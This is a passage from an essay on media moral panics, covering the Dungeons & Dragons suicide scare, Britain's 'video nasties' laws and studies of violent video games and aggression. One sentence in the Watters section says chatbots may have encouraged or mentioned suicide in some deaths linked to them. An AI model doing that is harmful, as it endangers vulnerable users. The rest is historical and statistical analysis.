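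By then the campaign had become part of what people now call the satanic panic. The Saturday Evening Post's *Disappearances & Dragons* (2019) describes this as a surge of anxiety in the 1980s that covered reports of ritual abuse, tampering with Halloween candy, heavy metal, horror films and role-playing games. Pulling taught at police seminars on "cult crime" and handed out a profile that described teenagers at risk as aged 11 to 17, from "all walks of life", and either over-achievers or under-achievers. According to the profile, a young person involved in satanic activity "will deny a great deal". An officer who followed it would therefore learn nothing from a denial, because innocent and guilty teenagers would both deny involvement.

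An accompanying questionnaire included a question about which god a suspect's character served and listed the answers officers should expect. Stackpole pointed out that many of these answers fitted only Dungeons & Dragons, though there were some 300 other role-playing games. A truthful player of another game could easily have sounded evasive.

Pulling's figures were also unreliable. She told a Richmond magazine that about 8% of the area's population, or some 56,000 people, was involved in satanic worship. She got 8% by adding her estimates of 4% of teenagers and 4% of adults. When a reporter explained that this came to 4% of everyone, she replied that 8% was probably conservative anyway.

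She also worked as an expert witness for defendants in murder trials. Stackpole noted that the defendants in the three trials she singled out in her book were sentenced to death or life without parole. Judges were sceptical of the theory. In a Missouri murder case, the trial court excluded expert testimony that the game had "desensitized" the defendant, Darren Molitor, and an appeal court agreed because the defence had not shown that the game had this effect on him.

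The Sixth Circuit's *Watters v. TSR, Inc* (1990) is the fullest American ruling on the suicide claim. Sheila Watters, a Kentucky mother, had sued the publisher, TSR, over the death of her son, a devoted player. Her only evidence that the game was dangerous was news coverage, cited in a sentence of her affidavit that said she had read about its "dangerous propensities" in the *Paducah Sun* and other publications. The judges ruled for TSR under negligence law and made no finding about the game's psychological effects. They saw nothing in the rulebooks that encouraged or mentioned suicide, whereas chatbots may have done so in some of the deaths linked to them.

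Most people heard the claim through the news. In September 1985 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment featuring Pulling and Gary Gygax, one of the game's creators. Cardwell found that two American news agencies carried 111 stories mentioning role-playing games between 1979 and 1992. He classed 80 as mostly hostile and three as mostly favourable. Another reader might have classed some differently, but not enough to reverse the result. Witt told his readers that no scientific study had linked the game to suicide, but only well into an article that opened with a series of violent deaths.

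### How many deaths to expect if the game did nothing

Some players of any popular game will die by suicide for reasons unconnected with it. Their number can be estimated by multiplying the number of players by the yearly suicide rate for people of their age. *Dungeons & Dragons and Burgers* (Kelly, 2022) reports a calculation of this kind by the pathologist James Zimring, in which 3 million teenage players and a rate of 12 per 100,000 give 360 expected deaths a year. Over about five years in the 1980s, campaigners pointed to 28 cases, including murders, while about 1,800 suicides would have been expected among players even if the game had no effect.

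Stackpole (1989), in *Game Hysteria and the Truth*, had already calculated how many suicides to expect among players, using the figure of 4 million players from his opponent Pulling's book. The suicide rate for Americans aged 15 to 24 had varied between 11.7 and 12.8 per 100,000, so he expected 468 to 512 deaths a year. Pulling had listed 125 deaths in all, about half of them murders.

Stackpole's figure is probably too high, because many players were younger than 15. TSR told Witt that most of its nearly 4 million players were aged 10 to 24, and suicide is far rarer at the younger end of that range. The CDC's *Suicide Among Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults* gives 1980 suicide rates of 0.8 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 14, 8.5 at 15 to 19 and 16.1 at 20 to 24. In 1992 the rates were 1.7, 10.9 and 14.9. If players were spread evenly over the three age groups, the average rate was about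 8.5 in 1980 and 9.2 in 1992.

The number of players is also uncertain. The *Watters* ruling says only that TSR's records showed more than a million copies sold, while Stackpole reported an estimate by David Arneson, the game's co-creator, of over 10 million copies worldwide. Since a group can share one set of rules, a million players is a cautious estimate.

| Assumption | Rate per 100,000 | Expected suicides a year |
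|---|---|---|
| 4 million players, all at the rate for ages 15 to 24 | 11.7 to 12.8 | 468 to 512 |
| 4 million, spread evenly over ages 10 to 24 | 8.5 to 9.2 | about 340 to 370 |
| 4 million, half aged 10 to 14 and half 15 to 19 | 4.7 to 6.3 | about 190 to 250 |
| 1 million, spread evenly over ages 10 to 24 | 8.5 to 9.2 | about 85 to 90 |

Most players seem to have been male, and young men's suicide rates were several times young women's, so all of these figures may be somewhat low. Radecki's 64 suicides over more than 13 years come to about five a year, compared with 85 in even the most cautious row of the table. With that many deaths, it would be surprising if none of the players had left behind monster drawings or notes that mentioned the game, because it was their hobby.

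The calculation shows that the list was not evidence of excess deaths. It doesn't support the stronger claims of Zimring, who called the game "if anything, protective", or Stackpole, who thought the statistics suggested "quite the opposite" of a link. The campaigners listed the deaths they had heard about, and nobody searched death records for players. If the game had raised the yearly number of deaths from 340 to 400, the list could have looked exactly the same.

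Cardwell's calculation is the weakest. He said that if the game had no connection to suicide, at least 1,060 players a year should have died by suicide, out of some 5,300 suicides at ages 15 to 24. That would require one in five young Americans to be a player, and he gave no source for that share.

### Studies of players

A few psychologists studied players, mostly with questionnaires and small groups. DeRenard and Kline (1990), in *Alienation and the Game Dungeons and Dragons*, compared 35 members of a campus role-playing club in Kentucky with 35 students who had never played. Fewer players than non-players reported that life felt meaningless (17% against 46%). More players scored as culturally estranged (49% against 23%), though this meant only that they took less interest in television, films and magazines. The groups did not reliably differ on six other measures.

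Among players, those who spent more money on the game were more likely to report feelings of meaninglessness (r = 0.61), as were those who played more often (r = 0.42). DeRenard and Kline could not tell whether heavy play made people feel alienated or whether alienated people turned to the game for a sense of purpose. They also suspected that people devoted to other hobbies might give similar answers.

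A study by Armando Simón found no significant correlation between years of playing Dungeons & Dragons and emotional stability. That is mildly reassuring, but people the game had seriously harmed might have stopped playing and so been missing from the sample.

Carter and Lester (1998), in *Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons*, came closest to testing the original claim. They gave a standard depression questionnaire to 20 male players and 76 male students. Depression scores were nearly the same, at 6.70 for players and 6.15 for students. On the one question about suicidal thoughts, the players averaged 0.35 and the students 0.18. Carter and Lester reported no difference because a gap that size could easily arise by chance with so few people. But the reported figures are compatible with anything from a slightly lower average among players to one about three times as high. *Role-play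 Games (RPGs) for Mental Health (Why Not?)* (2022) cites the study as showing that players did not differ from a control group, which makes the result sound firmer than it is.

A study of this size could not have tested whether the game caused suicides. At a rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, a group of 35 players would average one suicide in nearly 300 years. Researchers would have needed to follow about 100,000 players for a year to have a fair chance of noticing even a doubling of the risk. The research found no good evidence that the game harmed its players, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect on a few of them.

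### How the alarm faded, and what it cost

No decisive study ended the campaign. Cardwell thought it lost support because millions of people played and many parents knew players who were clearly fine. The charges had also shifted from casting hexes to suicide, then to murder, and by about 1990 to Satan worship, which fewer people would believe. Players had begun to organise in 1988, and Stackpole's reports gave them figures to use. In 1992 Radecki left his organisation. Cardwell had found that he kept claiming a University of Illinois faculty post he had never held. By early 1994 Pulling had stopped lecturing against the game, although television films were still blaming it for a murder.

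The panic did not obviously hurt the game's publisher, TSR. By Gygax's account, its sales quadrupled in the year after Egbert disappeared, though a new distribution deal may have contributed as much. Nobody seems to have measured the harm to players, so the evidence for it also consists of individual cases. In one, from 1984, a teacher denounced four pupils to their junior high school as Satanists because they played before lessons. Two were active in mainstream Protestant churches, and a third belonged to a strict fundamentalist one. One pupil's parents, who worked in law enforcement, investigated and confirmed the children's story. The teacher apologised, but the school kept its ban on playing before lessons. Cardwell says the pupils found the affair more funny than upsetting.

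Ted Dempsey, whose 15-year-old son killed himself in 1981, told Witt that he kept asking himself why he had not taken an interest in the boy's Dungeons & Dragons rulebook.

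## Britain's "video nasties", 1982 to 1994

The American campaigners against Dungeons & Dragons asked for warning labels and never got them. British campaigners against horror videos also relied on frightened parents and collected accounts of crimes, but they got a criminal statute in just over two years and a tougher one ten years later. They had a better case than Patricia Pulling on one point, because small children could hire films that no cinema would have let them see.

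### Films without a censor

Before a film reached British cinemas, the British Board of Film Censors, an industry body, watched it, cut it if necessary and gave it an age limit. Distributors did not have to submit videotapes to the Board. Video recorders went on sale in Britain in 1978, and the share of households with one rose from 3% in 1980 to 33% in 1986 (Barratt, 1998, *An investigation into the notion of "parental responsibility"*). The big film companies held back at first, afraid of piracy and of losing their cinema audiences. Small firms therefore filled the shelves, often with cheap horror and soft pornography whose British video rights could cost as little as £1,000 (Petley, 2012, *Are We Insane?*).

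In November 1983 the Conservative MP Graham Bright told the Commons that about 25,000 shops dealt in videos and that some 6,000 titles were in circulation (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1983). He said children pooled their pocket money to rent tapes, many of which cost only £1 or £2 a night. The Labour MP Gareth Wardell had found greengrocers in a Welsh village renting horror and pornographic videos to very young children. Police could use the Obscene Publications Act of 1959, but only against tapes already in the shops, and Bright said it sometimes took 18 months to two years to have any effect.

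The *Sunday Times* introduced the phrase "video nasties" to the national press in May 1982. The films it named included *The Driller Killer*, *Cannibal Holocaust*, *SS Experiment Camp* and *I Spit on Your Grave*, in which a woman murders the men who raped her. Bright's own definition, quoted in The Independent's *Film censorship*, was "Mutilations of bodies. Cannibalism. Gang rape." The nearest thing to an official definition was the list of films for which the Director of Public Prosecutions was prepared to prosecute dealers. It had 32 titles in the summer of 1983 and 51 by the following January (Sims and Melville-Thomas, 1985, *Survey of the opinion of child and adolescent psychiatrists*). In total, 72 films were on the list at some point. Almost half had already been shown in cinemas, many of them with cuts, according to Petley's 2021 review of Mark McKenna's *Nasty Business*.

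### The campaign

Mary Whitehouse, who ran the National Viewers' and Listeners' Association and had campaigned for years to clean up television, called the videos "appalling and utter filth" but admitted that she had not seen them. In February 1983 the *Daily Mail* began a "Ban the Sadist Videos" campaign, after the government refused to support Wardell's bill to stop shops supplying adult videos to children. In March Whitehouse wrote to every MP, and 150 replied that they would back a law. The Conservatives promised legislation in their manifesto and won the June election. The Home Office then had a bill nearly ready, and Bright, who had just come top in the ballot for backbenchers' bills, took it up.

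On 1 November 1983 Bright showed MPs a reel of extracts that a senior Scotland Yard officer had compiled, and several of them walked out. The reel was fair evidence that shops stocked films with such scenes, but the police had picked the worst moments from several films, so it was poor evidence of what children usually hired.

Meanwhile, newspapers reported crimes that defendants or their families blamed on videos. Petley reread the reports and found much in them that suggested other causes. The *Mail*'s 18-year-old "video rapist" had a low IQ, sniffed glue, had seven previous offences and had just left a detention centre. Another rapist, Christopher Meah, had suffered brain damage in a car crash, had taken drink and drugs before the attack and was on bail for two earlier assaults. His wife said that horror videos had changed his personality, but one of his two favourites, *The Thing*, has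 an all-male cast and no sex. Defendants also had a reason to blame a film, since doing so might shorten their sentences.

Ian Twinn, a Conservative MP, conceded that such cases might be few but told the Commons that even one was reason enough to support the bill. That reasoning, like the American senators' refusal to take a "calculated risk" with comics, would have justified restricting almost any book or film.

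It is hard to say how many people shared the alarm. Petley doubts that it was widespread and cites an October 1983 MORI poll in which 92% said no video had ever offended them. In the Commons, Twinn had already challenged what looks like the same figure, though he attributed the poll to Gallup. He said the 92% included a majority who had never watched a video. By his reading, 15% of people who hired tapes had come across an offensive one in the past three months, and 63% of the public wanted some censorship of sex and horror videos. Yet in March 1984, 65% told MORI that they opposed the government deciding which videos people could watch at home. Many people probably wanted the worst tapes removed from shops but did not want ministers to decide which others they could watch.

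### "Four in ten"

In December 1982 Wardell had asked the government to study what adult videos did to young children. The Home Office minister, Patrick Mayhew, refused, doubting that a study would produce reliable results even if researchers could do it without putting children at risk (Hansard, 1982). Both objections were reasonable, but the refusal left campaigners to produce the figures.

The Parliamentary Group Video Enquiry first met in June 1983. A minister later described its sponsor as an "informal all-party parliamentary group" (Hansard, 1987), though the Enquiry's name suggested an official committee. On 23 November, while the bill was in the Commons, the Enquiry published a first report claiming that four in ten children over six had seen a video nasty. The *Mail*'s front page read "Sadism for Six Year Olds". A second report appeared in March 1984 as the Lords debated the bill,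 and the *Mail* announced that half of all children had seen such films.

The numbers came from a survey of children, parents and teachers. The media scholar Martin Barker wrote a detailed critique of the Enquiry's work in 1984, and Petley, who relies on Barker, calls the four-in-ten figure "entirely phony". Other data from the time also make it hard to believe. Sims and Melville-Thomas reported that 40.9% of children had a video recorder at home in 1983. For the claim to hold, about as many children must have seen one of a few dozen particular films, out of some 6,000 on the market, as had a recorder at home. That is not quite impossible, because 80% of children aged 7 to 16 had watched videos outside their own home.

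The psychologist Guy Cumberbatch and his colleagues tested whether children's answers to this kind of question were reliable by asking about horror films that did not exist. Children claimed to have seen those too. Some were presumably showing off, and others may have confused one lurid title with another.

Even rare false answers can greatly inflate the result of a survey that counts everyone who ticks at least one title on a long list. Suppose a questionnaire lists the 32 films that prosecutors had named by the summer of 1983, and no child has seen any of them. If each child wrongly ticks any given title one time in sixty, the chance of ticking at least one is 1 − (59/60)³², or about 0.42. The survey would then report that about four in ten children had seen a video nasty. Real boasters probably tick several titles each, which would lower the total, but the example shows that a low rate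 of false answers could produce the headline figure.

Children may still have been watching unsuitable films. In the 1990s Tes' *Someone to watch over me* reported an estimate that a third of eight- to eleven-year-olds had seen a film rated 15 or 18. That is believable, but those ratings cover thousands of ordinary thrillers and comedies as well as horror.

Barlow and Hill (1985) edited the Enquiry's findings into a book, which went further and argued that the evidence suggested a causal link between watching violence and being violent. The evidence consisted of the surveys, psychiatric case studies, and the opinions of psychiatrists, paediatricians and teachers. The book also reported that children who were already aggressive were drawn to violent films. If so, aggressive children would have watched more of these films even if the films had no effect on them.

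### The Video Recordings Act

The bill passed its main Commons stages without a vote against it and became law in July 1984. The Board, renamed the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), had to examine every feature film on video, including those already on sale. It became a crime to supply an unclassified film, or to supply a film to anyone younger than its certificate allowed. Music, sport, religious and educational tapes were generally exempt. According to Petley, Ireland was the only other European Community country to do anything comparable.

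Parts of the trade had wanted a law. The distributors' association had complained to the advertising regulator about some of the goriest advertisements, and Petley's review describes how the Act helped the larger firms. Small labels could not afford to have their whole catalogues classified. By 1988 the number of distributors had fallen from about 140 to about 65, and six big companies had 80% of the market. Hollywood's late arrival would have hurt the small labels anyway, so the Act was only partly responsible.

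Researchers did little to fill the gap in the evidence. In 1987 the education minister, Angela Rumbold, was asked about research on video violence and violence in schools. She knew of nothing recent and pointed to the Enquiry's book.

### The murder of James Bulger

In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, abducted and killed two-year-old James Bulger on Merseyside. When a jury convicted them that November, the judge, Mr Justice Morland, said that exposure to violent videos might have encouraged them. Attention settled on *Child's Play 3*, an 18-rated film about a murderous doll, which Venables's father had rented a month before the killing. The boys had splashed James with paint and battered him, and the doll in the film dies spattered with paint and with its face pulped.

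Detectives had already gone through about 200 titles that the Venables family had rented and found no scene, plot or dialogue that they could say had influenced a boy to commit murder. The Independent's *Video link to Bulger murder disputed* quoted a detective who could not think where the judge had got the idea. The solicitor for Venables's father denied that the boy had seen *Child's Play 3*. Somebody also pointed out to police that in a Roald Dahl story available in Liverpool schools, two bullies drag a smaller child to a railway embankment, as James's killers had done. Any large collection of stories will include some that resemble a given crime, so a resemblance is weak evidence unless the child knew the story.

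The judge's remark became more specific as newspapers repeated it. The Independent first reported that he had spoken of violent videos in general. By the following April, its article *Child experts link crime to video nasties* reported that he had referred to scenes in *Child's Play 3*. The South China Morning Post's *UK destroys horror video but it's available in HK* credited him with finding a "striking resemblance" between the film and the murder. Video dealers across Britain began destroying their copies.

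The film also came up in the trial over the torture and murder of Suzanne Capper in Manchester. David Alton, a Liberal Democrat MP, later told the Commons that her killers had played her the film's soundtrack. In court, one defendant said that another had told Capper "Chucky's gonna play", using the doll's name, and that she herself had heard the word "Chucky" on a rave tape. The killers clearly knew the film, or at least its catchphrase, but that suggests only where they got their language, not why they wanted to torture someone.

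### The psychologists who had not changed their minds

Alton proposed an amendment that would have kept videos out of private homes if they offered children an "inappropriate model" or were likely to harm them psychologically. A few days before the debate, Elizabeth Newson, a professor of developmental psychology at Nottingham, released a paper, *Video Violence and the Protection of Children*. She argued that children had long faced poverty, abuse and neglect, but that easy access to gross violence on video was new. She thought this taught children to see brutality as fun and victims as less than human. The Independent reported that 25 leading psychologists now admitted they had been "naive" to deny a link between videos and violence.

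In *Video nasties*, a letter to The Independent, Newson corrected much of this. She had not claimed to have done new research. She had reviewed existing studies and sent her paper to the first three dozen or so eminent specialists she could think of, 32 of whom endorsed it. As far as she knew, none of them had changed their minds, because none had expressed an opinion on the subject before. At least one had. Andrew Sims, a signatory and former president of the Royal College of Psychiatrists, had surveyed psychiatrists about violent videos in 1985 and cited more than 1,000 papers linking media violence to aggression when he gave evidence to a House of Lords group in 1993. Newson's letter, dated 5 April, still refuted the story that the signatories had changed their minds. But a week later, according to Hansard (1994), one MP praised their "brave volte face" and Alton spoke of a major change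 from accepted orthodoxy.

Newson's argument from novelty also depended on killings by children being new. But in 1968, a decade before home video reached Britain, a court convicted 11-year-old Mary Bell of killing two small boys.

Alton told the Commons that he did not claim a proven link, but he cited a Home Office adviser, Susan Bailey, who had found heavy exposure to gratuitous violence in a quarter of 40 very violent young offenders. Like Fredric Wertham with his comic readers, Alton gave no comparable figure for other teenagers.

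That month Ann Hagell and Tim Newburn, two researchers at the Policy Studies Institute, published the missing kind of comparison, based on asking young offenders and ordinary pupils what they watched. *What young people choose to watch* (Newburn and Hagell, 1994), a letter defending the study, describes the two groups' habits as "remarkably similar". Hagell and Newburn found no evidence that the offenders were watching video nasties, and described the offenders' tastes as conservative and mainstream. The questionnaire included checks for false answers, which deals with the main worry raised by Cumberbatch's test. The study is good evidence that horror videos did not explain ordinary youth crime. It could not rule out an effect on a very few disturbed children, because a survey of ordinary offenders would include hardly any of them.

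The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, told MPs that arguments about evidence were largely irrelevant because it was "self-evident" that videos could be a bad influence on people. Other MPs asked why companies would spend fortunes on advertising if screens had no effect. Advertising does show that screens can influence people, but persuading a beer drinker to try another brand is very different from making a child violent.

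More than 220 MPs had signed Alton's amendment. Howard rejected it because it would have stopped adults from hiring any video unsuitable for children, and he offered a compromise that Parliament wrote into the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. Dealers now risked six months in prison for breaking an age limit and two years for supplying unclassified films. In November a Home Office minister, David Maclean, had said that he could see no way to make the law tighter. A few months after the new Act, he called the research "inconclusive" and relied on common sense (Hansard, 1995).

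### Two questions in one clause

The 1994 Act required the BBFC to give special weight to the harm a video might do to its viewers or, "through their behaviour", to everyone else. This wording, quoted in the article *New Labour versus Horny Catbabe*, joins two questions that the campaign had failed to separate for twelve years: whether a film is bad for the child who watches it, and whether it will make that child, or an adult, hurt somebody else.

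Answering the second question requires a kind of evidence that nobody in the campaign produced, but the first requires much less. In 1982 a BBC radio programme surveyed 28,000 children about their bedtimes, and Tes (1982) reported that quite a lot of them wrote in to say that films like *The Exorcist* had kept them awake for several nights. These letters cannot show how common the problem was, but a child who says a film kept her awake is describing a harm she felt, soon after its likely cause. James Ferman, the BBFC's director, worried about films that would frighten children or confuse them about how to behave, and neither worry assumes that films cause crime.

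The case for classifying videos without proof that they caused violence rests on parents' need for information as well as on fear. Parents could not judge a tape from its box, and shopkeepers could not check thousands of tapes. Parents today likewise cannot watch every AI-made cartoon on a children's video platform. Cinemas already had age limits, which hardly anyone regarded as a panic. The Conservative MP John Whittingdale, while complaining of the "hysteria" around the Act, later said its virtue was that it extended to the home a protection that already existed in the cinema. An age limit also restricts adults very little, since they can still hire the film.

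This argument has limits, because a certificate could not stop a child watching a film that an adult had brought home, as MPs pointed out in 1983. In 1994 Alton passed on a story about a six-year-old who had used the family's membership card to get an 18-rated film from a shop. The argument also doesn't justify the Act's power to refuse a film any certificate, which kept it from adults too. Supporters of such a ban have to show either that age limits don't protect children or that the films lead to violent crime, for which the Enquiry, Newson and the trial reports failed to supply evidence.

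Most of the 72 films have since been re-released on disc, some with cuts, and British adults can buy them legally. A shop that sells an 18-rated one to a child still commits an offence.

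## Violent video games and aggression

In December 1993, while British MPs were still arguing over horror videos, US senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on video games. Most of the attention went to *Mortal Kombat*, in which a player could finish a fight by tearing out the loser's spine, and *Night Trap*, in which vampires drained the blood of actresses. According to the 2026 essay *Moral Panics and the Video Game Debate*, the average game of the time involved puzzles, sports or jumping between platforms. The senators, like the MPs who watched Graham Bright's reel of extracts, were looking at the worst examples.

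Lieberman threatened a law if the industry did not act. By the end of 1994 the console makers had set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which still rates games by age in North America. The Comics Code had removed whole genres from sale, whereas the new ratings left adults free to buy *Mortal Kombat*.

People had worried about violence in games since at least 1976. *Playing a Dangerous Game* (Burton, 2025) begins with *Death Race*, an arcade game in which players scored points by running over gremlins, and ends with the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado. Two students killed twelve other students and a teacher there in April 1999 before killing themselves. Both had played *Doom*, in which the player walks through corridors shooting demons. Politicians and journalists blamed the game within days, and the lawyer Jack Thompson spent years suing companies over what he called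 "murder simulators".

*Doom* was one of the most popular games of the 1990s, so many boys who never hurt anyone had played it too. The US Secret Service and Department of Education later reviewed school attacks and found that about 12% of attackers had shown an interest in violent video games. That is not high for teenage boys, though investigators working from case files will have missed some players.

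Dave Grossman, a former army officer, argued that shooting games might turn children into killers. He said that people have an inborn reluctance to kill, that armies learned to overcome it after the Second World War by drilling soldiers on man-shaped targets, and that shooting games put children through the same drill. Psychologists mostly tested a milder idea, the general aggression model, which holds that repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, and that this makes aggressive feelings and acts more likely. They have now studied games far more thoroughly than anyone studied comics or horror videos, and technology executives cite the results when people worry about AI.

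### Noise blasts, hot sauce and parents' reports

Experimenters cannot set out to make people violent, so they measure stand-ins for violence. The most common test is a reaction-time contest. A volunteer plays a violent or non-violent game for perhaps 15 minutes, then races an opponent, who usually does not exist, to press a button. The winner of each round chooses how loud a blast of noise the loser hears, and often how long it lasts. Louder and longer blasts count as more aggression. In another test, volunteers decide how much hot sauce to put on the food of a stranger who dislikes spicy food.

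These choices may show a passing wish to annoy somebody, but they differ from violence in almost every other way. The experimenter has presented the blast as an allowed move, nobody gets injured, the victim can't hit back, and the volunteer doesn't risk punishment. Maya Mathur, a Harvard epidemiologist who thinks games probably have some effect, has still said it is unclear how well such tests predict behavior in ordinary life.

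Another problem is that the contest can be scored in many ways. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, cite a count of more than 125 published papers that used it and more than 155 ways of turning the blasts into a score. A researcher can use the blasts' loudness, their length or the two multiplied together, and can average all the rounds or use only the first. Suppose games have no effect, and a researcher tries five unrelated scores, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Scores from the same blasts overlap, so the true chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

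Experiments can also mislead because of the games they compare. A shooter and a puzzle game may differ in difficulty, pace or competitiveness as well as violence, and losing at a difficult game can annoy anybody. Hilgard et al. (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, varied violence and difficulty separately and found that neither made players more aggressive. They also found no link between aggression and the relative length of the index and ring fingers, a rough marker of exposure to testosterone before birth.

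Surveys avoid the artificial contest by asking about real behaviour, such as hitting people or getting into fights, but usually the same teenager reports both the games and the aggression. A boy who enjoys shocking researchers may exaggerate both, creating a false correlation between them. Some British children, for example, claimed to have seen horror films that did not exist. Przybylski and Weinstein joke that a researcher who analysed exaggerated answers carelessly could blame the 2004 game *Spider-Man 2* for teenage promiscuity.

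Researchers can also choose how to measure violent gaming. A large project in Singapore asked children eight questions about the content of their games. In one paper, the researchers measured violent gaming with three of these, including how often players helped each other, with more helping counted as less violence. In a second paper, they used four questions, two of them new, and split them into separate measures of violent and non-violent content. In a third, they used four questions but didn't identify them.

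Reports by parents, teachers or classmates avoid the problem of people boasting about their own aggression, though a parent sees little of what happens at school. All these measures mostly capture shoving, shouting and arguing, because serious violence is rare.

### The pooled analyses and the missing studies

When studies disagree, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives larger studies more weight. *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), by the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues, is the best-known meta-analysis on violent games and combined studies of more than 130,000 participants. They concluded that violent games were "a causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and that players became less empathetic and less helpful. In the experiments they rated best, the effect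 on aggressive behaviour was r = 0.21. Another psychologist, Rowell Huesmann, wrote that their analysis left no room for doubt.

Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn replied in the same journal with *Much Ado About Nothing*. They argued that recent analyses of the outcomes closest to serious aggression had found little relationship with violent games, and that Anderson's team had made methodological errors.

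Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder made the most damaging criticism seven years later, after reanalysing Anderson's data. They were looking for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published study of that size would show a correlation of at least about 0.20, even if the true correlation were 0.05. A meta-analysis that averaged those studies would give a precise estimate that was far too high.

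Under publication bias, small published studies report larger effects than big ones, and too many results fall just inside the threshold of significance. Hilgard and his colleagues found both signs in the experiments on aggressive behaviour, most clearly among those that Anderson's team had rated as best practice. They estimated that the true short-term effect was at most 0.15 and might be as low as 0.02. One of their methods gave 0.08. An experiment needs about 140 volunteers to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, and about 960 for an effect of 0.08. Four in five of the "best practice" experiments had fewer than 140.

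Anderson, with Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman, accepted that selective publishing had distorted the record but thought it had exaggerated the effects only modestly. How large the exaggeration seems depends on which statistical correction one trusts, and no correction can recover unpublished studies. Hilgard's team found that across 37 surveys with 29,113 participants, the correlation between violent play and self-reported aggression stayed at about 0.21 after correction. But these were one-time surveys, so the correlation may exist because aggressive children like violent games.

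### Studies that followed the same children

The psychologist Ferguson argued that experiments on adults could not settle how video games affect children. In 2015 he pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and estimated the influence of video games on aggression at r = 0.06. Two researchers who reran his analysis with a different statistical model got r = 0.055 for violent games.

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) includes only studies that followed the same young people for between three months and four years. The 24 studies had more than 17,000 participants in total, with average ages from 9 to 19. The analysis counts only physical aggression, such as hitting someone or being sent to the principal for fighting, according to *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical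 Aggressive Behavior* (2018), a press release from Dartmouth, the researchers' university. Children, parents, teachers and classmates reported the aggression.

The meta-analysis found that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with a coefficient of 0.106 after adjusting for the children's initial aggression. The coefficient was 0.078 after also adjusting for everything else the original studies had measured. There was no sign of publication bias. This was a careful answer to critics, since it measured physical aggression after the game playing and accounted for children who were already aggressive.

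Both sides accepted roughly these numbers but disagreed about what they meant. Prescott and colleagues thought the case that violent games increase aggression had been made. Ferguson told Scientific American that an effect this size was close to meaningless and might come from flaws in the studies. The effect accounts for 0.6% of the variation in aggression. Of every 100 players in the heavier-playing half, about 52 or 53 would also be in the more aggressive half, compared with about 57 if the correlation were Anderson's 0.21.

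In 2019 Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele suggested that the meta-analyses by Anderson, Ferguson and Prescott agreed more than the dispute over them implied. They reanalysed all three, looking at the whole spread of results rather than whether each average was significant. They concluded that in all three, violent games increased aggression in most settings, but the effects were "almost always quite small". After correcting Anderson's data for publication bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.14, with about three quarters of the true effects above 0.10 but only a tenth above 0.20.

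Mathur and VanderWeele's reanalysis is the most useful contribution to the dispute because it shows that researchers whose positions sounded irreconcilable had produced overlapping figures. It can't show that the figures are right, because if every study overstates the effect a little, three pooled analyses can agree and all be too high. In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, critics objected that the reanalysis treated good and bad meta-analyses as equally sound. Mathur replied that she had never claimed to repair the flaws in the original studies, only to show that the apparent conflict came partly from how people report averages.

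In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people in total, in a preregistered analysis and found an overall correlation of r = 0.059. They gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as using a standard aggression scale, relying on official ratings of a game's violence, or questioning more than one person about each child. Among the ten samples with at least three points, the correlation was 0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero.

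The type of measure made the biggest difference. The effect was 0.026 in studies that used a standard scale with no room to adjust the scoring, and 0.113 in the others. Effects were no larger in long follow-ups than in short ones, though they should have been if small harms accumulated over the years.

These are strong points, but the analysis has weaknesses. The researchers decided in advance to call any effect below 0.10 too small to matter, though they admit that one reviewer wanted the threshold at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2. The comparison between the ten better samples and the rest was exploratory. Ferguson also ran several of the pooled studies himself, including both preregistered ones, so a reader cannot fully separate the effect of better methods from the effect of having a sceptical research team.

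The two camps made similar complaints about each other's evidence on ethnicity. Prescott and colleagues had found the largest effect among white participants and none among Hispanic ones. James Sargent, one of the three researchers, suggested in the Dartmouth release that the best-known critic had found no effect because he worked mostly with Hispanic samples. The release did not mention that the difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant in only one of the team's two models. Drummond and colleagues replied that most of the Hispanic participants came from studies in Laredo, Texas, which had used well-validated aggression scales, so the better scales could explain the null results just as well as ethnicity could.

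| Pooled analysis | What it combined | Estimated effect on aggression (r or similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | Experiments rated best practice | 0.21 |
| Hilgard's reanalysis, 2017 | Anderson's experiments, corrected for missing studies | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | 101 studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | 24 long-term studies, over 17,000 participants | 0.078 with all controls |
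| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 long-term samples, about 21,000 participants | 0.059 overall; 0.012 in the ten better samples |

### A study with its analysis fixed in advance

Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute and Netta Weinstein of Cardiff University designed their 2019 study to remove as many of these choices as they could. They preregistered it, and a journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle before they collected any data, so the journal could not later reject the paper because its results were dull.

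In March 2018 a polling firm recruited 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, and a parent or other carer of each. The sample matched the census on region, social class, age and gender. The carers first rated their child's conduct over the past month on five statements from a questionnaire that doctors and schools use widely, such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them". After the carers left the room, the teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and said how long they played each on a typical day.

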